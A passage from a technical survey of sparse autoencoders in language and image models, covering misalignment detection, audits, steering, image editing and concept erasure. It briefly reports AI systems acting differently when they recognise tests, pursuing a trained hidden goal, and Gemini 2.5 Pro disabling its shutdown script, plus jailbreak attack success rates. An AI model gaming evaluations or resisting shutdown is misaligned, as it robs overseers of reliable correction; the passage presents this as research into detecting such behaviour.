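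Researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, and ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most. To test which of these could cause misalignment, they added each latent's decoder direction to the original model's activations. They then kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The latent that caused the most misalignment represented a "toxic persona".

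Subtracting this latent's direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. This is stronger evidence than the latent's effect on the original model, because the researchers had selected the ten latents for that effect. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. This supports the description of the latent without relying on the dictionary.

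The latent's activity distinguished the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before the ordinary test of their answers showed a problem, so Wang and colleagues propose using it as an early warning. These models came from the same set of experiments that identified the latent, so how well it detects other kinds of bad behaviour is unknown. Once the latent is known, early warning becomes a detection task, for which a probe may work better.

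*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Harmful training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

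### Uses in model development

*Qwen-Scope* applies latents to several routine jobs in building a language model. One is to find out whether a benchmark contains more questions than it needs, which normally requires testing many models on it. The Qwen Team instead counts the latents that its questions activate. If cₙ is the share of these that n random questions activate on average, and F is the total number, the redundancy score is

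(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

for a benchmark of N questions. The score is high when a few questions already cover most of the latents and each further question adds little. Across 17 benchmarks, it had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure of how well small subsets reproduce the full ranking of 26 model checkpoints.

Comparing the latents that two benchmarks activate also shows how much the benchmarks overlap. Of the latents activated by GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% are also activated by the harder MATH benchmark, while only 10% of MATH's are activated by GSM8K. The Qwen Team concludes that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K. The figures do not fully support this, since MATH does not activate the other 37% of GSM8K's latents. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap in latents had a correlation of 0.68 with similarity in models' scores, or 0.76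 after an adjustment for general ability.

The team also built a toxicity detector without training a classifier. From 4,000 labelled texts in each language, it selected the latents that were active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. The detector flags any text that activates at least one of them. Its F1 score in English exceeded 0.90, and latents selected in English worked well in many other languages. But half of the test texts were toxic, so the score does not reflect the base-rate problem described earlier. If a detector had precision and recall of 0.90 on that test, only about 8% of its flags would be correct on a website where 1% of texts are toxic.

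The team also used latents to change models. It reduced unwanted switches between languages by penalising the relevant latents during fine-tuning. To teach a model not to repeat itself endlessly, the team activated repetition latents to produce examples of this rare failure for reinforcement learning.

### Auditable detectors of AI-written text

Detecting AI-written text is a known task with plenty of labels, but the clues that give such text away are largely unknown, and a student accused of cheating has reason to ask what they were. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector from latents in four layers of Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model describe each latent and discarded those whose descriptions predicted their activity poorly (a rank correlation below 0.7). A logistic regression on the remaining latents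 classifies the text, so an auditor can list the concepts that contributed most to the decision.

The table compares AUCs on texts like those used in training and on two collections of unfamiliar texts.

| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Counts of grammatical and stylistic features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
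| Latents of the original Gemma | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| The same, with the dictionary adapted to the task's texts | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The adapted dictionary did best on unfamiliar texts. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, it caught 89% of the AI-written texts in the COLING test set, while the fine-tuned model caught 53%. This seems to contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that latents generalise worse than raw activations. But the main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the original Gemma's activations. Latents of the fine-tuned detector generalised as poorly as the detector itself, so the advantage may come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from the latents. There is better evidence that latents let people inspect the decision with little loss of accuracy, although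 one in 20 honest writers would still be falsely accused at this cut-off.

### Audits before release

AI companies have begun to use interpretability when they test a model before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The auditors knew which concept they wanted to suppress, and latents did no better than an ordinary steering vector.

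Latents have a clearer role when auditors do not know what is wrong. In an experiment by Marks and others, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find out what it was. The DeepMind team counts the discovery of such a goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. This kind of experiment is a fairer test of discovery than finding a striking latent in an ordinary model, because the group that trained the model knows the right answer.

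Latents can also reveal errors in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the linear probe, so the probe also benefited from the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, by looking at which tokens in other text activated it most. The dictionary was more convenient, mainly because public websites already show what activates each latent.

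### When a dictionary is worth its cost

A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries has 4,097 parameters, compared with about 537 million for the single-layer dictionary costed earlier. The choice between them depends mostly on what the user already knows:

| Situation | What to try |
|---|---|
| The concept is known and labelled examples exist | A linear probe on the raw activations |
| The concept is known, but no examples isolate it | Latents chosen by their descriptions, compared with simple baselines |
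| The people affected need an explanation of each decision | A sparse probe on latents with tested descriptions |
| The concept is unknown | Reading the model's outputs, then an existing dictionary |

It makes sense to read a model's written reasoning before using a sparse autoencoder, because reading takes little effort and is sometimes enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, DeepMind's researchers read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they told it that shutdown took priority, it complied every time.

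If reading turns up nothing, searching a published dictionary takes little effort. Training a new one makes sense when no suitable dictionary exists and the user expects to ask many open-ended questions about the same model or collection of texts. With either dictionary, the user should then label examples of any suspected concept, check that the pattern holds without the latent, and train a probe if the concept needs continued monitoring.

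## Steering language models with latents

If a latent stands for a concept, changing the latent while the model runs should change what the model writes. This is simple to do, but latents often steer less well than a plain prompt, and strong steering can damage unrelated abilities.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

Let x be the activation at one token, zᵢ the latent's value there and dᵢ its decoder direction. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the direction:

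x′ = x + αdᵢ

This needs only one column of the decoder, and it changes every token by the same amount whether or not the latent was active.

Clamping sets the latent to a fixed value c. The encoder computes all the latents, the user replaces zᵢ with c, and the decoder builds a new activation. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, the user also adds back the original error e = x − x̂:

x′ = x̂(zᵢ → c) + e = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

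Ablation is clamping to zero:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

If α and c are both 10 and a latent has the value 4, addition contributes 10dᵢ to the activation and clamping contributes 6dᵢ. Ablating the latent subtracts 4dᵢ, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing.

Leaving out the error e removes everything the dictionary failed to capture, so the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to the latent. To measure one latent's effect, Hoang and colleagues therefore compare reconstructions with and without that latent, leaving the error out of both. To test how ablation affects task accuracy, they add the error back.

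In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began bringing up the bridge in its responses. One example is not enough to tell how often steering works, or whether asking the model to mention the bridge would have worked as well.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept already had a latent.

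The researchers used each method to steer the model toward a concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero, while scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 settings per concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

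For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the result to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. The table shows averages over the four sites, with detection measured by AUC.

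| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Good detectors were often poor at steering. The linear probe's direction was among the best for detection but steered worse than the latents. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

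The latents may score low partly because their descriptions are inaccurate. Wu and colleagues note that automated descriptions often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A latent with a wrong description scores badly even when it reliably steers the model toward something else.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used many of the wrong latents, because a latent that responds to a concept often does not make the model produce it. Image models have a similar gap between detection and intervention. To distinguish responding to a concept from producing it, Arad et al. first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. The latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list.

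The output score measures what happens when they strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They add ten times the value of the most active latent on that prompt, then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V)p

and subtract the value of P without steering. If steering raises a token from almost no probability to first place with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

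In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in early layers mostly had high input scores, while those in late layers mostly had high output scores. Few latents had both. One early latent was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A later latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a moderate strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Latents with high scores on both measures tended to produce words that go with the concept. For example, one whose top token was "contact" produced "lenses".

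Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, repeated with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

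They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their selected latents with AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own repetition of AxBench, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It closed about a third of the gap to prompting at layer 20 and about an eighth at layer 31. The comparison with other methods also favours the latents, because their average covers only the concepts whose latents passed selection, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. The method offers no way to steer toward a concept whose latent fails the test.

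Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the latents' labels instead. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users attach to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but still lower than prompting. Removing the output score from their selection of latents made only a modest difference, so inaccurate descriptions may explain much of AxBench's result. But the tags were also easier concepts, and prompting scored higher on them too, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also criticise AxBench for using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.

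Selecting latents better may not make their effects predictable. The output score comes from one neutral prompt, and Hoang and colleagues found that very few latents change the output in the same direction across contexts.

### Side effects of steering toward refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They recorded the latents that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped the candidate latents on 250 test prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. They added the reconstruction error back, so this error cannot explain the side effects below.

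| Measure | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 56% | 29% | 43% | 33% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

Refusal steering blocked more harmful single prompts than a safety prompt did, but it lowered benchmark accuracy much more. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so accuracy fell because the model answered more questions wrong. On MMLU, it picked answer C far more often than any other. Steering with a latent for philosophy also lowered accuracy, sometimes by more, which suggests that the damage is not specific to refusal. Refusal steering had similar effects on accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B.

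Gentler steering worked better against attacks that add an optimised string of text to suppress refusals. Clamping two refusal latents to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 13%, while MMLU accuracy fell by three points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt, which would leave most ordinary requests unsteered.

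In June 2026, He and colleagues reported a similar experiment on Qwen3, in which they added a refusal latent's direction at every token except the first. In the 4-billion-parameter model, refusals on XSTest rose from 69% to 95% for harmful prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. XSTest includes safe prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On WildGuard, refusals rose from 41% to 55% for harmful prompts and from 4% to 31% for safe ones.

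As the steering strength increased, refusals of harmful prompts rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, probably because the intervention was disrupting the model. Adding a random latent also reduced these refusals almost to zero, which shows that the choice of latent matters. He and colleagues counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so the results do not show whether the steered answers were sensible. They also did not measure fluency or accuracy on other tasks. They used a difference-in-means direction for refusal to choose the layer, but did not report how well that direction steered the model.

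### Why steering vectors decompose badly

A difference-in-means vector can steer a model without any dictionary, but it does not come with an explanation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that passing the vector through a sparse autoencoder and reading off the active latents gives misleading results.

Researchers built a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. In each pair, one prompt ended with an answer that showed the behaviour and the other with an answer that did not. When a sparse autoencoder encoded this vector, the most active latent had a value of 95.0. The same latent had a value of 89.1 for a vector of zeros, and most of the other top latents were also the same. The encoder's biases therefore produced most of the apparent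 explanation of the steering vector.

This happens because ordinary activations share a large constant component. That component has a strongly negative dot product with the top latent's encoder weights, and a positive bias cancels it. A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Making the vector longer does not restore the component.

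The other obstacle is that a steering vector needs negative coefficients. Suppose that three latents have the values (3, 0, 1) on the prompts with the behaviour and (1, 2, 1) on those without it. The difference is

v = 2d₁ − 2d₂

An encoder that allows only non-negative latents cannot represent −2d₂. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the latents active on either set of prompts were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. A negative coefficient can also make an unrelated latent appear active. One latent was rarely active on either set of prompts but became active on the steering vector because it had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a latent that the vector suppressed.

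Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately, then subtracting one set of latents from the other, as in the example above. This keeps the encoder's inputs like those it was trained on and allows negative differences, but it combines the errors of two reconstructions. They had not yet tested whether a vector built this way steers as well as the original.

### Timing in diffusion language models

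Diffusion language models revise a whole text over many denoising steps, so a user also has to decide when to steer. The steering experiment in *DLM-Scope* applied steering at every step. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) argue that this wastes effort and harms the text, because different properties form at different points in the denoising.

Researchers trained autoencoders on four models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and selected latents that differed between contrasting texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. In the small model MDLM, topic latents completed half of their rise in the first 2% of denoising, while sentiment latents took 23%. In Dream, all the properties formed in the last quarter of denoising.

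Their method changes each selected latent j by

αr w(t)δⱼ

and adds the reconstruction error back. Here δⱼ is the latent's average difference between the contrasting texts, α is the overall strength, and r reduces the strength for properties that are easy to steer. The weight w(t) depends on how much of the property's total growth occurs in each block of steps. If four blocks contain 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the growth, their weights are 1, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17.

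A simple model shows why varying the steering strength can help. Suppose steering with strength αₜ at step t has an effect sₜαₜ and does damage ½cₜαₜ². For a fixed total amount of damage, the total effect is greatest when αₜ is proportional to sₜ/cₜ. If eight blocks have the same cₜ but steering works in only one, steering only that block gives √8, or about 2.8, times the effect of steering all eight equally, for the same total damage. If steering works equally well in all eight, varying the strength gives no gain.

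Zhou and colleagues report that their schedule balanced control and text quality better than constant steering or steering within a fixed interval, across seven tasks and all four models. Nobody can observe sₜ and cₜ directly, so the method uses the growth of the latents as a substitute, but a property may not appear exactly when the model is easiest to influence.

### Checking a steering claim

A steering claim needs a baseline of matched strength, since the same α can have very different effects along different directions. Wu and colleagues chose each method's best strength on separate prompts, while Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring matches interventions by their effect on next-token probabilities. The baselines should include a plain prompt and a difference-in-means vector, because a random latent is much easier to beat.

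The test also needs a measure of fluency. If it only counts target words, a model that writes "hair" over and over will score well, and Arad and colleagues' hair latent produced this kind of text at high strength. Such text can also score well on perplexity because repetition is easy to predict, so a judge should read the text too.

Finally, researchers should test the steered model on unrelated tasks and on prompts where the new behaviour would be wrong, using the same steering strength that produced the reported effect. Fluent answers can still be incorrect, and AxBench's three scores do not test factual accuracy or reasoning.

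## Editing images with latents

Steering an image model works like steering a language model, except that the user can also choose where in the picture to make the change. In principle, a user could recolour a dress without changing the background.

### Masked interventions

A masked intervention adds a latent's decoder direction only at selected image positions. Surkov and colleagues built a tool in which a user paints the region to change. If Mₚ is 1 at painted positions and 0 elsewhere, the activation xₚ at position p becomes

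x′ₚ = xₚ + αMₚdᵢ

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and α is the strength. The model generates the image again from the same prompt and noise, with this addition at one block during the chosen denoising steps. The timing matters, since early edits can change the layout while later ones affect only style or texture. Adding the direction straight to the activation also keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error out of the picture.

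A mask limits where the edit enters the network, but the edit's effects can spread because later attention layers carry information from the edited positions to the rest of the image.

The same strength α can be too weak for one object and too strong for another, so Tinaz and colleagues scale it at each position by the overall size of the latents there. Another option is to add a multiple of the latent's current value, βzᵢdᵢ, which changes only the places where the latent is already active. In a picture of a sloth at a barbecue party, this could remove the strings of lights in the background, but it can't add lights where their latent is inactive.

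*SAEdit* (2025) edits the representation of the prompt instead of the image. It trains an autoencoder on the output of the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors, and adds a scaled direction to the vector for a single word, such as "man". This requires no mask. However, Shabalin and colleagues point out that a dictionary trained on the text encoder is less likely to show which concepts the image network uses.

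### Editing under classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance takes the noise prediction from the empty-prompt pass and adds w times the difference between the prompted and empty-prompt predictions. An edit that changes both predictions by the same amount leaves this difference unchanged, so guidance does not amplify the edit. Suppose adding a direction changes the prediction of either pass by δ, and subtracting it changes the prediction by −δ. The table shows the effect on the combined prediction, including for w = 7.5, the value Yeung and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

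| Edit | Change in the combined prediction | With w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add in both passes | δ | δ |
| Add in the prompt pass only | wδ | 7.5δ |
| Add in the prompt pass, subtract in the empty one | (2w − 1)δ | 14δ |

The two passes do not respond identically in a real model, but Surkov and colleagues saw the same pattern in SDXL with a latent for tiger texture. When they added its direction in both passes, no texture appeared, even at twice the strength used for the other two methods. Adding it only in the prompt pass worked, and adding it there while subtracting it in the empty pass worked best. The calculation suggests that much of the combined method's advantage comes from making a larger edit, so a fair comparison would have to adjust α. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default, so a single addition is enough.

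### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues created RIEBench to measure how well images can be edited by transferring latents from one generation to another. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig" in place of "bunny". The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the animal in each. The goal is to make the bunny picture more like the pig picture by changing a limited number of latents.

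To choose the latents, the researchers average each latent's value over the outlined region and compute

score = zᵢ(pig) / Σⱼ zⱼ(pig) − zᵢ(bunny) / Σⱼ zⱼ(bunny)

A latent that makes up 8% of the total activity on the pig and 1% on the bunny scores 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. For most edits, they add the highest-scoring latents where the pig was and subtract the lowest-scoring ones where the bunny was. To delete an object, they compare it with its background, then subtract the object's latents and add the background's latents inside the object's outline.

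The nine categories are changing, adding and deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background and style. The researchers began with 50 examples per category and kept those in which the two images showed the intended difference and the outlines were right. This left 20 to 47 examples per category, 296 in all. The filtering probably made the test easier than ordinary editing.

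The researchers compared editing with latents to two alternatives. The first transfers individual neurons, of which there are 51,200 in each block. The second, activation steering, adds the whole activation from the pig's region and subtracts the whole activation from the bunny's. For each method, they used CLIP to measure how similar the result was to the edit prompt and LPIPS to measure how much it differed from the original image.

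In eight of the nine categories, editing with latents brought the image closer to the edit prompt than editing with neurons or activation steering did, for the same amount of change to the original image. The exception was deletion, where the object often moved somewhere else. Activation steering was still highly effective. Transferring more latents brought the results closer to those of activation steering, as expected, because all the latents together approximate the whole activation. The advantage of a dictionary therefore comes from leaving out the parts of the activation difference that the edit does not need.

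Yeung and colleagues ran all 296 pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found no clear advantage over using the activations directly. They adjusted every method to change the image by the same amount, then measured the gain in CLIP similarity to the edit prompt. At an LPIPS of 0.15, the gain was 0.184 with their own dictionary and 0.139 with the plain difference in average activations. At 0.25, the gains were 0.337 and 0.319. The 95% intervals extended more than 0.1 on either side of these figures. But they transferred every latent that differed, so their method couldn't benefit from selecting a few. They also edited only the bottleneck, where Surkov and colleagues had found weak effects in SDXL Turbo.

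### Which block to edit

In RIEBench, most of the latents selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from SDXL Turbo's style block, and most of those selected for the other five categories came from its detail block. These counts do not measure how much each block contributed to the result. When Surkov and colleagues activated latents with an empty prompt, detail-block latents produced abstract images, while composition-block latents often produced recognisable objects. Latents in the detail block therefore seem to need a suitable scene to act on. Shabalin and colleagues found a similar limit in FLUX.1, where steering worked only if the prompt was related to the latent.

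The composition block may be the better choice for adding an object that the scene does not suggest. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used the same dictionaries to find latents for 20 kinds of object, and those from the composition block outperformed the others in preliminary tests. One edit, for example, added sandwiches to a picture of bears.

### Finding a latent from a text query

RIEBench selects latents using the finished target image, which someone editing a picture usually doesn't have. Practical editing requires selecting a latent based on a written request. In September 2026, *D-Scope* introduced a method that does this without written descriptions of the latents.

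The researchers generate 10,000 images and record where each latent is most active in each one. For every latent, they keep the 64 images with the strongest activation and cut out a small patch around the most active position. SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, turns each patch Pᵢⱼ into a vector. The average of these vectors, weighted by the activation aᵢⱼ, represents the latent:

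vᵢ = norm(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ norm(E(Pᵢⱼ)))

Here E is the image encoder and norm scales a vector to length 1. The search cannot retrieve latents active in fewer than 64 images. A user can inspect the patches behind any latent it returns.

If t(q) is the normalised text vector for a request q, direct retrieval compares t(q) itself with each vᵢ. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the vector for a reference phrase q_base:

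r_direct = t(q)

r_contrastive = norm(t(q) − t(q_base))

In both cases, the method chooses the latent with the largest dot product r · vᵢ.

### Editing a red dress

Suppose the model has drawn a woman in a dress from a prompt that did not mention a colour, and the user then asks for a "red dress". The reference phrase is "dress". If the prompt had asked for a green dress, the reference phrase would be "green dress".

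A simplified space with one axis for "dress" and another for "red" shows why the reference helps. Let "dress" be (1, 0) and "red dress" be (0.90, 0.44), so the object dominates the phrase. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" and rescaling to unit length gives (−0.22, 0.97).

| Latent | Patch vector | Direct score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses of any colour | (1, 0) | 0.90 | −0.22 |
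| Red clothing | (0.30, 0.95) | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Direct retrieval chooses the latent for dresses, which is of little use because the picture already contains a dress. Contrastive retrieval chooses the latent for red clothing instead. In the real example in *D-Scope*, subtracting "dress" likewise ruled out latent 14,976, which mostly represented the dress itself.

A segmentation model then outlines the dress, and the method marks the corresponding positions in the model's grid. At each denoising step t, it changes the activations by

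x′ₜ,ₚ = xₜ,ₚ + Mₚ ρ R(t) û

where û is the chosen latent's decoder direction at length 1, and R(t) is the typical length of an activation at that step, measured on 200 unedited images. If R(t) is 100 and ρ is 0.15, every position on the dress receives a vector of length 15, and all others receive nothing. The prompt and the starting noise stay the same.

Raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 for latent 5,824 did not bring the dress any closer to the request, but it nearly doubled the change to the rest of the image.

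### Results on 1,000 edits

The researchers tested the method on 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The concepts cover colour, material, texture, appearance (such as curly hair) and physical state (such as an open umbrella). The original prompt leaves the property unspecified in half of the contexts and specifies a conflicting one in the other half.

The experiments used two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives. The target gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the request, and the outside change is the LPIPS distance from the original image outside that region. The table gives both, multiplied by 1,000. The latents come from dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty and a decoder bias initialized to the mean activation.

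| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain, outside change | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9, 393 | 36.4, 290 | 39.3, 421 |
| Difference between paired activations | 38.8, 147 | 29.0, 60 | 34.8, 219 |
| One latent, contrastive query | 33.4, 166 | 21.7, 52 | 30.0, 242 |
| One latent, direct query | 26.2, 164 | 21.5, 56 | 23.1, 224 |

All the masked edits changed the rest of the picture much less than rewriting the prompt did. This advantage comes mainly from the mask, since masked edits that use the difference between paired activations have it too. The dictionary lets a text query replace the paired target image, with a moderate loss of accuracy. With contrastive queries, the best dictionary for each of the three models achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from paired activations. The averages over 15 dictionaries were 79%, 69% and 82%.

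Contrastive queries beat direct ones for every dictionary on every model, raising the average gain by 40%, 11% and 44%. They also reduced change outside the target region for 8 of the 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 on Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. The stronger edits may not have been consistently more local because the search relies on what activates a latent, while the spread of an edit depends on what the latent's decoder direction does to the model. Colours and textures were easier to change than physical states.

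The SANA results also show that dictionaries trained on a one-step model can edit images in a related, slower model. Edits in the slower model caused larger changes outside the edited region, but this was also true of edits made with paired activations, so the dictionaries are probably not the main cause.

### Dictionaries with too few usable latents

The search can only return latents that are active often enough to have 64 patches. To see what affects this, the researchers trained 150 autoencoders with 18,432 latents each, covering two models, five layers, three sparsity rules (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the activations or initializing the bias.

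Reconstruction accuracy did not reliably predict how many latents were usable. One TopK dictionary, trained at an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt without centring, explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its latents, or about 280. In a sample of 184 latents, only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 images.

For editing, the researchers used dictionaries from a middle layer, which had 373 to 18,298 retrievable latents each. On every model, the three dictionaries with the fewest retrievable latents gave the smallest gains. Initializing the decoder bias to the mean or geometric median of the activations made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many latents retrievable in the L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, and raised the gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK dictionaries already had more than 12,000 retrievable latents without this step, and adding more did not consistently help.

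### Choosing the strength

The gains in *D-Scope* are best-case figures. For each edit, the researchers tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5 and reported the one with the highest target gain. If a useless direction produced ten gains scattered randomly around zero, the highest would usually be positive, so a positive gain is weak evidence without a random latent for comparison. The researchers also used SigLIP 2 to choose the latent and the strength and to score the result, which favours edits that match how SigLIP 2 measures red. Comparisons between latents and paired activations are more reliable because the researchers picked from the same strengths for both, although only the latents were chosen with SigLIP 2.

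Someone editing a single picture can reasonably try ten edit strengths and pick the best by eye, but an automatic system needs another way to choose. Baker trains a linear probe to recognise the concept in a block's activations, then finds the weakest addition that makes the probe detect the concept at 95% of the masked positions. This takes about 100 billion arithmetic operations per concept, compared with 31 quadrillion for a search that generates and scores images.

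The test inserted each of 20 objects into pictures of the other 19. The score was the average change in a classifier's output for the inserted object, divided by the average change for the others, so a score of 1 means the edit was not specific to the object. For three of four ways of selecting latents, the probe's strengths scored about as well as strengths taken from an image-based search for removing objects (2.59 and 2.48, for example). For Baker's own selection method, they scored lower (1.99 compared with 2.64). But the score ignores the direction of each change, so an edit that made the image look less like the intended object could also score well.

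## Erasing concepts from image generators

Concept erasure means preventing a trained model from drawing a chosen thing, such as an object, an artist's style or explicit content, while preserving its ability to draw everything else. Retraining the model without the unwanted pictures is very expensive, so most erasure methods adjust the finished model's weights. Methods based on sparse autoencoders instead change the activations during generation. Because the weights stay the same, a user can switch the erasure of each concept on or off, but anyone who has the model's files can also remove the safeguard.

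### The three scores of UnlearnCanvas

The usual benchmark comes from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*. They collected photographs of 20 kinds of object and converted each photograph into 60 artistic styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles. After erasing a concept, such as dogs, a researcher generates images from simple prompts and computes three percentages:

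- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images from prompts about dogs in which the classifier does not recognise a dog.
- In-domain retain accuracy is how often the classifier recognises the other objects, such as cats.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is how often the classifier recognises the styles.

Later studies average the three scores. If the classifiers made no mistakes, a method that did nothing would score 0, 100 and 100, for an average of 67. Two of the nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse than this on objects, including ESD, a popular fine-tuning method, which averaged 64.

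None of the three scores measures image quality, which the benchmark reports separately as FID. After ESD erased an object, the model tended to produce images with no identifiable object, which the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". These images count as successful erasures. Most blank images would also count, because a classifier guessing among 20 objects would pick the erased one only 5% of the time.

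### SAeUron

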